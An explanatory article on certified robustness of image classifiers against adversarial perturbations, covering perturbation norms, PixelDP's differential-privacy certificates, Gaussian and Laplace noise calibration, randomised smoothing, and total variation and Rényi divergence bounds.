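# Certified robustness from noise: how randomised networks get guaranteed bounds on adversarial examples

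## What are adversarial examples, and what can noise guarantee against them?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. A neural network might label a photograph correctly but put a copy that looks the same to a person in a different class. One way to defend a network is to add random noise to the image, or to the output of an early layer, every time the network makes a prediction. The noise reduces accuracy somewhat but allows a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size, however the attacker finds it, can shift the network's answers by more than a known amount.

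A classifier here is a function that takes an image and returns one of K labels. Neural networks usually compute a score between 0 and 1 for each label, with the scores summing to 1, and return the label with the highest score. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) opens with a familiar example of an attack, a small sticker on a stop sign that could make a self-driving car read the sign as a yield sign. Some definitions count an attack as successful if the new label differs from the one the network gave before, while others require it to differ from the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the network's original label was correct.

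### Measuring a perturbation

Nobody has a good formal account of which changes people can see. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* that researchers therefore limit the attacker to changes whose norm, a measure of length, is at most some small number r. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The infinity-norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

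Take a grey image of four pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7). An attacker might alter two of them a lot or all four by a little:

| Change to the four pixels | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (+0.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the 2-norm these are attacks of equal size. In the other two norms they are not, and they disagree about which is larger.

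The differences are modest with four pixels, but they grow with the size of the image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Changing every number by 0.01 gives a change with infinity-norm 0.01 and 2-norm about 0.55. Conversely, a guarantee against all 2-norm attacks of size 0.5 covers infinity-norm attacks only up to about 0.009. To match an existing infinity-norm guarantee of 0.1 on handwritten digits, Lecuyer and colleagues would have needed a 2-norm guarantee of 2.8, roughly ten times what their method could deliver. Most results for Gaussian noise concern the 2-norm and should not be taken as strong statements about the infinity-norm.

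The number reported for a perturbation's size also depends on how a paper scales its colour values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Some papers rescale these to the interval [0,1] and others to [−1,1], which is twice as wide and so doubles the number given for every perturbation. A change of 8 steps out of 255 is 0.031 on the [0,1] scale and 0.063 on the [−1,1] scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) give the first conversion for reference in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, test their networks against an infinity-norm attack of 0.06 on inputs between −1 and 1, which is about as strong as an attack of 0.03 on the [0,1] scale that Li and colleagues use.

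Rescaling that doubles r also doubles the standard deviation σ of the noise. For Gaussian noise on the image, the bounds depend on the ratio r/σ, so the rescaling doesn't affect the proofs. But it makes values of r harder to compare between papers, because an r of 0.5 in one may equal an r of 0.25 in another.

A perturbation with a 2-norm of 1.0 on the [0,1] scale can change one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

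### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

A defence is empirical if the evidence for it is that the attacks tried so far have failed. Such defences have a poor record. Lecuyer and colleagues describe how one team proposed distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and a stronger attack then broke it. Other researchers argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter outside the laboratory, because even a slight camera movement rotates and rescales the picture, but a later attack withstood both changes.

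The empirical defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right label for the attacked images. The method is motivated by robust optimisation, a rigorous theory that requires the worst possible perturbation of each training image. Finding that perturbation is NP-hard for common network types, so in practice the trainer uses whatever perturbation an attack finds. Adversarial training works well, but it proves nothing about any single prediction because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed.

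A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius, can change a prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how an attacker searches, so it also holds against attacks that haven't been invented yet. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at that radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at r = 0.5 in the 2-norm on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The same classifier labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly.

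The first robustness certificates did not use noise. Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, but in early 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either certify a prediction or decline to, and may decline even when the prediction is safe. The conservative methods of that time followed a perturbation through the network layer by layer, or bounded its effect with an optimisation problem, and they tended to depend on particular architectures. Noise-based certificates are also conservative, but they work with any layers after the noise, which is why they reached ImageNet when the alternatives did not.

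Noise permits a proof because the noisy versions of an image and of its attacked copy overlap. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image gives a cloud of possible noisy images centred on the original. Doing the same to the attacked copy gives a second cloud, centred a distance r away. When r is much smaller than σ, the clouds largely coincide, and most noisy images could have come from either. The later layers receive only the noisy image, and no computation on it can make the two cases easier to tell apart than the clouds already are. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and privacy researchers call it the post-processing property.

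Random noise can hide an adversarial perturbation only through its component along the direction of the attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a total length of about 14, far more than an attack of length 0.5, but its standard deviation along the attack's direction is only 0.25. Cohen and colleagues' explanation that large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones is therefore broadly right but slightly overstated.

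Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate concerns the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, and that the original label may be wrong. An image that someone has already attacked can carry a valid certificate for the wrong class. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same label with an expected score of 0.75 for every input, and so certifies every input while ignoring what the input contains. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where the images are clean and the true labels are available, but a deployed system doesn't have those labels. Norm bounds also leave out some kinds of manipulation, such as rotating or shifting the image, which can change many pixel values by a large amount while barely changing how the image looks.

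### Differential privacy, with pixels for records

The first certificates based on noise borrowed their mathematics from differential privacy, a theory about releasing statistics from a database without exposing the people in it. Call two databases neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

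P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, changing one record barely alters the distribution of outputs, so the output reveals little about that record. Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and an answer has probability 0.60 on one database. Its probability on a neighbouring database must lie between about 0.53 and 0.67, since the inequality holds in both directions. Larger parameters allow much larger changes. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the setting for which Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks, the probability could fall from 0.60 to 0.20.

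Lecuyer and colleagues saw that this definition doesn't require a database of people. They treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. If "differ in one record" is replaced with "differ by at most r in a chosen norm", the inequality limits how far a small perturbation can move the distribution of the network's predictions. A short argument turns that limit into a certificate. In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) studied a version of privacy based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They showed that this privacy condition and the robustness condition are the same statement about different spaces, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero.

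Differential privacy was already well known in machine learning as a way to train models privately, so its use in these certificates is easy to misunderstand. In private training, the database is the training set, neighbours are training sets that differ in one example, and the output is the finished model. The usual algorithm limits the size of each example's gradient (its contribution to an update of the model) and adds noise to the update, so that nobody can infer much about any one example from the model. The certificates instead rely on noise added during prediction. They protect the answer for one test image but don't make the training data any more private. Lecuyer and colleagues state explicitly that neither guarantee implies the other.

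Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, found that standard private training is not enough for strong robustness certificates. This is partly because limiting gradients and adding noise to updates slows training, and a model that has not converged tends to have large gradients at test images, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. To get certified robustness as well as privacy, they also added noise at prediction time and trained on several perturbed copies of each example. They averaged the copies' gradients before limiting the size of the result, so the extra copies did not weaken the privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, this gave up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the leading earlier method that combined the two, at the same level of privacy.

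### One draw or the most likely label

A network with internal noise can give different answers to the same image on different runs. There are two ways to build a classifier from such a network, with different guarantees.

The randomised network answers from a single draw of noise. Suppose it labels a picture of a cat as cat, dog or fox with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It is then wrong 40% of the time on this picture. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest probability (or, in the version of Lecuyer and colleagues, the highest average score). It always answers "cat", which is correct. These probabilities are how often each label occurs over repeated draws of noise, not the scores that the network computes on any one run.

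Suppose an attacker perturbs the picture, and a proof limits the shift in any label's probability to 0.10. At worst, cat falls to 0.50 and dog rises to 0.40. The randomised network's error on this picture rises from 40% to 50%, but the smoothed classifier is still correct because cat still leads. If the limit were 0.20, dog could overtake cat, and there would be no certificate at this size of attack. Pinot and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that, in general, a lead of more than 2ρ is safe if no label's probability can move by more than ρ.

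The natural guarantee for the randomised network limits how much accuracy an attacker can take away on average over the whole distribution of images. It does not guarantee that any particular answer is safe. The attacker must choose the perturbation before the noise is drawn, and so tries to maximise the probability of a mistake. The smoothed classifier gets a radius for each input, which is large where one label dominates and zero where the top two are equally likely. This guarantee is stronger but harder to obtain. Nobody can compute the label probabilities of a real network exactly, so the smoothed classifier has to estimate them by running the network many times, and its certificates hold with high probability instead of with certainty.

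### How the results arrived

Before anyone proved guarantees for averaging predictions over noise, two groups cited by Cohen and colleagues had used similar techniques as heuristic defences. In February 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues released PixelDP, which used the privacy argument to certify predictions against 1-norm attacks with Laplace or Gaussian noise, and against 2-norm attacks with Gaussian noise. They presented it as the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet. In September 2018 Li and colleagues replaced the privacy inequalities with Rényi divergence and obtained larger radii from the same noise.

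Two papers came out in February 2019. Cohen and colleagues derived the largest 2-norm radius that can be certified for Gaussian noise from the label probabilities alone, and called the technique randomised smoothing because their proof no longer involved privacy. Pinot and colleagues, who cite all three of the other papers, studied the randomised network itself and bounded how much accuracy it loses under attack when the noise comes from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Their 2021 paper also bounds how far such a network's error on new images can exceed its error on the training images.

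## How does a differential privacy guarantee become a robustness certificate?

PixelDP, the defence built by Lecuyer and colleagues, returns the label with the highest average score. A_k(x) is the score of label k on one run with image x, and E[A_k(x)] is its average over the noise. A certificate at radius r guarantees that the winning label keeps the highest average score on every image x′ within distance r of x.

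The (ε, δ) inequality holds for the noisy versions of any two images at most r apart, and the scores inherit it with the same ε and δ by post-processing. For any set S of possible scores, let T be the set of noisy images that the later layers map into S. The scores are in S exactly when the noisy image is in T, so the inequality for T is also the inequality for S. This proof requires the later layers to receive only the noisy image, so it would fail if a connection carried the clean image past the noise.

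### From probabilities to average scores

So far the inequality limits the probabilities of sets of scores, but the classifier compares averages. Lecuyer and colleagues get from one to the other with a lemma that they call "a rather obvious but not previously enunciated property" of differential privacy. If a random score A always lies between 0 and 1 and is (ε, δ)-private at distance r, then for any x and x′ at most r apart,

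E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

The proof treats an average as an area. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, plot the probability that the score exceeds t. The area under that curve is the average score. For instance, a score that is 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half exceeds t with probability 1 up to 0.2, with probability ½ from there to 0.6, and never after that. The area is 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4, which is also the mean. "The score exceeds t" is an event like any other, so the privacy inequality applies to it at every t:

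E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A(x) > t) dt

≤ ∫₀¹ [e^ε · P(A(x′) > t) + δ] dt

= e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

The last term is δ because the interval has length 1. For scores between 0 and b it would be bδ, and for unbounded scores the lemma gives no bound, so the scores have to be normalised before averaging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, still presents the step in this form, one threshold at a time.

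If the network outputs a single label on each run instead of graded scores, A_k is always 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of label k. The lemma then reduces to the definition of differential privacy. Everything below therefore holds for label probabilities as well as average scores, and Cohen and colleagues use the probability version when they compare PixelDP's bound with their own.

### The condition on the scores

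Let k be the top label on x. An attacker can hurt it by lowering its average or by raising a rival's. The lemma limits both, since x is as close to x′ as x′ is to x. For the top label, rearranging it gives a floor:

E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε.

For a rival label i, swapping x and x′ gives a ceiling:

E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The prediction is safe if the floor lies above the ceiling of every rival. Multiplying through by e^ε turns this into the PixelDP robustness condition:

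E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

where the maximum runs over the labels other than k. Only averages on x itself appear in it, so nobody has to search for x′. The exponent is 2ε because the proof allows the attacker a factor of e^ε on the top label and another on the rival.

Take a network with two labels that gives the top one an average score of 0.9 and the other 0.1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the top label can't fall below 0.52 and the rival can't rise above 0.21, so the prediction meets the condition. With ε = 1 and the same δ, the lower bound drops to 0.313 and the upper bound rises to 0.322, so the prediction fails it. The prediction is still safe, because the two averages sum to 1 and a rival limited to 0.322 leaves the top label with at least 0.678. The condition misses this because it takes the worst case of each bound separately.

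Whether a network produces a lead this large depends on its training, not on the proof. The proof doesn't require noise during training, but when Lecuyer and colleagues trained without it, their certified accuracy fell to nearly zero.

### Why δ is not a failure probability

A certificate with δ = 0.05 always holds. Privacy researchers often read δ as the chance that the guarantee breaks, and they keep it extremely small for that reason, but here it doesn't mean that the certificate fails one time in twenty. The averages run over every possible draw of noise, including the unlucky draws that δ is there to cover. Because no score exceeds 1, those draws can shift an average by at most δ, and the term (1 + e^ε)δ accounts for that shift in full for both the top label and the rival.

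Lecuyer and colleagues therefore describe the test as exact for any value of δ. It has a probability of failure only when the averages are estimated from a finite number of runs. This means δ can take whatever value gives the largest radius, and the best values are far larger than anyone would accept for a database of medical records.

### How much noise buys which guarantee

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where b is its scale, and a standard deviation of σ = √2 · b. Suppose that independent Laplace noise on each pixel has produced the noisy image z. The density of z given x, divided by its density given x′, is a product over pixels of

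exp((|z_i − x′_i| − |z_i − x_i|) / b).

By the triangle inequality, each exponent is at most |x_i − x′_i| / b, so the product is at most exp(r/b), where r is the 1-norm of the difference between the images. Since this bounds the density ratio at every point, it also bounds the ratio of probabilities for every set, and Laplace noise is therefore (ε, 0)-private with ε = r/b. The standard deviation of the noise is σ = √2 · b = √2 · r/ε.

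With δ = 0 the robustness condition only asks that the top average exceed the rival's by a factor of more than e^(2ε). This gives the certified radius in closed form:

r = (b/2) · ln(top average / rival average).

For 0.9 against 0.1 the result is 1.10b, or 0.78σ, in the 1-norm. (Lecuyer and colleagues use the symbol σ for b when they compute the largest certified size, so a reader who takes it for the standard deviation there will be out by a factor of 1.4.)

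Gaussian noise is less simple, because its density ratio has no upper limit. The logarithm of the ratio, known as the privacy loss, follows a normal distribution with mean r²/2σ² and standard deviation r/σ, where r is now the 2-norm. However large ε is, the loss sometimes exceeds it, so δ can't be zero. The standard theorem from the privacy literature states that the noise is (ε, δ)-private if

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · r/ε, for ε no larger than 1.

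Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, solve the two calibrations for the radius r, which gives bε in the 1-norm for Laplace noise and σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) in the 2-norm for Gaussian noise. These radii apply when the noise is added to the image itself. If it is added after some layers with sensitivity Δ, Δr replaces r in the calibrations, which divides both radii by Δ.

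The restriction to ε ≤ 1 matters because the formula fails when ε is large enough. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, prove that for large ε the standard deviation of the noise must be at least r/√(2ε). This bound falls more slowly than the formula's standard deviation, which is proportional to 1/ε. At δ = 0.05 the two expressions cross near ε = 13, and beyond that point the formula definitely prescribes too little noise. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) also sets out to prove that this formula, and an older one with 2/δ in place of 1.25/δ, can fail to provide the stated level of privacy.

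In both calibrations, ε is proportional to r when σ is fixed, so doubling the size of an attack doubles ε. Privacy researchers call this property group privacy because it originally described what happens when several people's records change together. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, an attack of size 0.04 gives ε = 0.41 and one of size 0.08 gives ε = 0.81. Doubling the size again would give ε = 1.62, which is outside the range of the Gaussian formula. Doubling ε squares the factor e^(2ε) in the robustness condition. Under Laplace noise, a prediction that leads by a factor of 9 would therefore need to lead by a factor of 81 to be certified at twice the radius.

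For a general (ε, δ)-private computation, group privacy can cover twice the distance between images only by applying the inequality twice, through their midpoint. This gives 2ε but also raises δ to (1 + e^ε)δ. With Gaussian noise, the formula applies directly at the larger distance, so δ does not change.

### Finding the largest radius

The noise level is fixed once the network is running, so the remaining task is to find the largest r for which some pair (ε, δ) satisfies both the calibration and the robustness condition. There are two unknowns, but one is easy to eliminate. For a given ε, a larger δ always gives a larger radius, so the best choice is the largest δ that the scores allow:

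δ = (top average − e^(2ε) · rival average) / (1 + e^ε).

Cohen and colleagues make this substitution in an appendix, which leaves only ε to search over, from 0 to 1 or to the point where δ reaches zero, whichever comes first. The table shows the search for averages of 0.9 and 0.1. Its last column replaces the standard formula with Balle and Wang's exact condition.

| ε | Largest δ allowed | Radius from the standard formula | Radius from the exact condition |
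|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | none | 1.05σ |
| 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.152σ | 1.04σ |
| 0.50 | 0.237 | 0.274σ | 1.00σ |
| 0.75 | 0.145 | 0.361σ | 0.91σ |
| 0.94 | 0.069 | 0.390σ | 0.79σ |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.386σ | 0.72σ |

With the standard formula, the best pair is about ε = 0.94 and δ = 0.069, which gives a certified radius of 0.39σ. At smaller ε, the formula requires a lot of noise per unit of attack size, while at larger ε, the scores allow only a small δ. The value of δ hardly matters near the optimum, and fixing it at 0.05 still gives 0.388σ.

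On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, this certificate covers attacks up to a 2-norm of about 0.098. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single colour value by 25 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by a little under half a step each. Lecuyer and colleagues set σ by picking a target attack size and requiring ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 at that size, which makes σ about 2.54 times the target. Our two-label prediction would then hold against attacks up to 99% of the target size. Predictions with a larger lead have certificates that extend beyond the target, while many others have smaller certificates or none.

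For fixed averages, the radius is proportional to σ, but the averages also depend on σ, so adding noise does not always increase the radius. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, too little noise gives a weak certificate, while too much destroys the information about the class, at which point the top label no longer has a lead to certify.

### Where the argument loses strength

Most of the shortfall in the example comes from the standard Gaussian formula. Its proof relies on choosing σ so that the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Balle and Wang point out that this condition is sufficient for (ε, δ)-privacy but not necessary. The privacy loss has a positive mean, so it exceeds zero at least half the time, and the method can't prove privacy with ε = 0 for any δ below ½. But Gaussian noise with σ = r/(2δ) is enough to provide such privacy. With δ = 0.4, this result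 certifies a radius of 0.8σ in the example, twice what the full search over the standard formula found.

The necessary and sufficient condition subtracts a second term, which the standard proof throws away:

Φ(r/2σ − εσ/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2σ − εσ/r) ≤ δ.

The standard proof also replaces the normal tail probability with a simpler upper bound. At ε = 0.94 and δ = 0.069, computing the tail exactly would raise the radius from 0.39σ to 0.54σ, and then restoring the second term would raise it to 0.79σ. An attack of size 0.39σ at ε = 0.94 needs a δ of only about 0.0016, roughly one-fortieth of the 0.069 that the formula gives.

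In their privacy experiments, Balle and Wang found that exact calibration removed at least a third of the noise variance. Here it removes about three quarters for the same (ε, δ) pair. The exact condition also changes the best pair, giving a largest radius of 1.05σ at ε = 0. The top label's probability then only has to lead by more than 2δ, because each of the smoothed classifier's label probabilities can change by at most δ.

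The formula's limit on ε also restricts the certified radius when the network is very confident. Even if the top label scored 1 and every rival 0 on every noisy copy, the standard calibration would certify no more than 0.57σ. The exact condition has no such ceiling, and neither does a conversion that Zheng and colleagues prove. For Gaussian noise on the image, their conversion gives (ε, δ)-privacy with ε = r²/2σ² + (r/σ)√(2 ln(1/δ)). It certifies slightly less in the running example, about 0.38σ, but its radius keeps growing as the scores approach 1 and 0.

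Even with exact calibration, PixelDP's certificate is weaker than it could be, because it relies on a single pair (ε, δ). At any given distance, Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of pairs, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. PixelDP uses the same pair for the lower bound on the top label's probability and the upper bound on the rival's, although the two bounds are tightest at different pairs. For an attack of size 1.28σ, the pair ε = 0.82, δ = 0.27 gives the best possible upper bound, 0.5, for a rival that starts at 0.1. For a top label that starts at 0.9, the same pair gives a lower bound of only 0.28, when the best possible is also 0.5.

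*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) repeats the PixelDP argument with the entire privacy curve. It uses f-differential privacy, which limits how well any statistical test can tell two inputs apart from the noisy output. The lower bound on the top class's probability and the upper bound on the runner-up's can then each use the part of the curve that makes them tightest. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 1.28σ, the same as Cohen and colleagues had obtained without privacy.

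## What does it mean for a randomised network to be robust?

PixelDP's certificates apply to the smoothed classifier. For the randomised network itself, a changed label is a poor test of an attack, because the label can change between runs on the same image. For the earlier picture of a cat, with label probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, two runs on the unaltered image disagree 54% of the time. Pinot and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of answers in their 2019 paper.

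A randomised network can be modelled as a probabilistic mapping, a function M that takes an input x and returns a probability distribution M(x). The network's answer is a sample drawn from M(x). This answer may be a label or the features at a hidden layer, so the same definitions apply at the point where the noise enters and at the final output. A deterministic network h is the special case in which M(x) is a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on the single answer h(x).

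### From a changed label to a shifted distribution

For a deterministic classifier, the prediction-change risk at radius r is

P_x [ some τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ r gives h(x + τ) ≠ h(x) ],

where x is a random input from the data distribution and ‖τ‖ is the size of the perturbation τ in the chosen norm. This is the share of inputs whose label an attacker can change. The general version needs a measure d of how far apart two distributions are, and a tolerance ρ:

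PC-Risk_r(M, ρ) = P_x [ some τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ r gives d(M(x + τ), M(x)) > ρ ].

The mapping M is robust with parameters (r, ρ, γ) if this risk is at most γ. This means that, for all but at most a share γ of inputs, an attacker who changes the input by at most r can shift the distribution of answers by at most ρ.

The table gives an invented example with three kinds of picture. In it, d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The attacked probabilities are the worst that any perturbation of size r can produce.

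| Picture | Share of inputs | Cat, dog, fox before the attack | Cat, dog, fox after the worst attack | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 35% | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blurred | 5% | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a tolerance of ρ = 0.20, no picture counts as a failure and γ can be 0. With ρ = 0.10, the blurred pictures fail, so γ must be at least 0.05. With ρ = 0.05, the ordinary pictures also fail, so γ must be at least 0.40. The three triples describe the same network at the same r.

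The deterministic risk is a special case of the general risk. The total variation distance between two point masses is 0 if their labels agree and 1 if they don't, so any ρ below 1 recovers the original definition.

### Change is not error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) named the deterministic version in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, which sorts existing definitions of a successful attack by what the new prediction h(x + τ) must differ from. For prediction-change risk, this is the prediction on the original input; for corrupted-instance risk, the true label of the original input; and for error-region risk, the true label of the perturbed input. The three agree if the classifier labels every original input correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

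They can give very different results when those conditions fail. In one setting that Diochnos and colleagues study, inputs are strings of random bits and the label is 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule uses 2 bits, while the learned rule requires those 2 and 18 others. An attacker has to flip 10 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, which makes it look very robust. But the attacker needs only about one flip on average to set the 2 relevant bits to 1, and then the true label is 1 while the learned rule almost always still returns 0. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a misclassified input in every case.

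Small changes to a photograph rarely change its true label, so the main concern is whether the network was right to begin with. Prediction-change risk does not measure this. A network that gives cat, dog and fox a probability of ⅓ each, whatever the picture, has zero risk for every r, ρ and d. Pinot and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that a classifier choosing uniformly at random is very robust but completely inaccurate.

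They still prefer to define robustness without true labels, because neither the attacker nor the model's owner knows the true distribution of images and labels, and the owner wants to check the model before deploying it. If ρ is small and M(x) gives the correct label a high probability, M(x + τ) must too. ρ is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy on clean images, and together they limit how much accuracy an attacker can take away.

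### Almost every input, or every input

With γ = 0, the inputs that break the tolerance have probability zero under the data distribution. The theorems about noise prove a slightly stronger bound, which holds at every input. When the noise is added to the image, the distance between the two distributions of noisy copies depends on τ and not on what the image shows. Pinot and colleagues therefore drop γ when they state these theorems. They admit that robustness under their general definition is hard to show. For a network without such a theorem, showing it would require finding the worst perturbation of each input.

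The 2021 paper drops the risk altogether. It calls a randomised classifier robust if, for all x and τ,

‖τ‖ ≤ r implies D(M(x), M(x + τ)) ≤ ρ,

where D is the total variation distance or a Rényi divergence. Pinot and colleagues describe this as a local Lipschitz condition. An ordinary Lipschitz condition would make the allowed shift proportional to the size of the perturbation, whereas this one sets a single limit for everything within distance r.

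Because the condition no longer refers to a data distribution, it must also hold for inputs that no camera would produce. A deterministic network can't meet it if the inputs fill the whole cube of possible pixel values and the network uses at least two labels. Some pair of inputs closer together than r will then lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and the total variation distance between their answers is 1. The 2019 definition is more lenient, since it would count only the share of real inputs near a boundary. Noise makes the uniform condition achievable because it makes the label probabilities change gradually across the boundary.

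### Total variation and Rényi divergence

The simplest candidate for d is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 otherwise. This works for deterministic networks, but for noisy ones it would treat a shift of 0.001 in one probability as a complete change. Pinot and colleagues instead look for a measure that suits classification, is strong enough to bound other measures, and can be computed.

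The total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν is

TV(μ, ν) = max over events A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

On infinite spaces, the maximum in the definition of total variation distance is a supremum. For a finite set of labels, the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Some papers, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), leave out the half, so their values are twice as large.

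For the ordinary picture in the table, the total variation distance is 0.10. This is also the probability that a draw from one distribution differs from a draw from the other when the two are drawn jointly so that they match as often as possible. Independent draws before and after the attack would differ 57% of the time, but most of that comes from the network's own randomness, which the best joint draw removes. Total variation suits classification because a wrong answer is an event, and the probability of any event can change by at most this distance.

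The total variation distance between a network's answers is hard to compute, because each label probability is an integral over the noise in thousands of coordinates, passed through many nonlinear layers. Repeated runs can estimate the distance for one x and one τ, but they can't find the worst τ. The Rényi divergence of the answers is no easier to compute. But the divergence of the noise has a simple formula for many common kinds of noise, and any upper bound on it also holds for the answers. For Gaussian noise, total variation has a simple formula too, which the 2021 paper uses.

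If μ and ν have densities p and q, the Rényi divergence of order λ is

D_λ(μ ‖ ν) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln ∫ p^λ q^(1−λ), for λ > 1.

The integral is the average of (p/q)^λ over draws from ν. A larger λ gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under μ than under ν. As λ falls to 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ p ln(p/q), provided the divergence is finite for some λ above 1. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the maximum divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q. If the maximum divergence between the output distributions is at most ε in both directions for every pair of neighbouring inputs, the computation is (ε, 0)-differentially private.

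For the ordinary picture, the values are:

| Order λ | Attacked from clean | Clean from attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.130 |
| ∞ (maximum divergence) | 0.288 | 0.182 |

The numbers grow down each column. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order λ rises, so a bound at λ = 10 also holds at every lower order.

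The two columns differ because the divergence is not symmetric. The 2019 definition puts the attacked distribution first, while the proofs of its theorems put the clean one first. This mismatch doesn't matter when the bound holds for every pair of inputs within r, since either input can then be treated as the clean one. Rényi divergence also fails the triangle inequality, according to the appendix of *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), although a weaker version relating different orders holds. Total variation satisfies the inequality, so a shift of at most ρ within distance r implies a shift of at most 2ρ within distance 2r, by going through the midpoint. That step isn't valid for Rényi divergence of a single order.

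### Converting one into the other

Pinot and colleagues move between measures with a short lemma. If d₁ ≤ φ(d₂) for all pairs of distributions, where φ is a non-decreasing function, then robustness under d₂ with parameters (r, ρ, γ) implies robustness under d₁ with parameters (r, φ(ρ), γ). An input that stays within ρ under d₂ for every allowed perturbation also stays within φ(ρ) under d₁, so the share of failures can't grow. (The printed proof has an inequality the wrong way round, but the lemma is correct.)

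Applied to Rényi divergence and total variation, it needs the following inequality, which Pinot and colleagues prove for every order λ ≥ 1. If D_λ(μ ‖ ν) ≤ ρ, then TV(μ, ν) is at most the smaller of

(3/2) · √(√(1 + 4ρ/9) − 1) and (e^(ρ+1) − 1) / (e^(ρ+1) + 1).

Both expressions come from lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never larger than the Rényi divergence of a higher order. The first starts from

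KL ≥ 2·TV² + (4/9)·TV⁴.

In *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszár's f-divergences. Part I*, Gilardoni attributes this bound to Kullback and Vajda. It sharpens Pinsker's inequality, which has only the squared term. Solving the bound as a quadratic equation in TV² gives the first expression.

The second starts from another inequality of Vajda's:

KL ≥ ln((1 + TV)/(1 − TV)) − 2·TV/(1 + TV).

This is awkward to solve for TV, so Pinot and colleagues replace the subtracted fraction with 1, the largest value it can take. When the two distributions are close, the fraction is nearly 0, so the replacement loosens the inequality by almost one unit of divergence. At ρ = 0, where the distributions are identical, the second expression still allows a total variation distance of 0.46.

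| ρ | Pinsker, √(ρ/2) | First expression | Second expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
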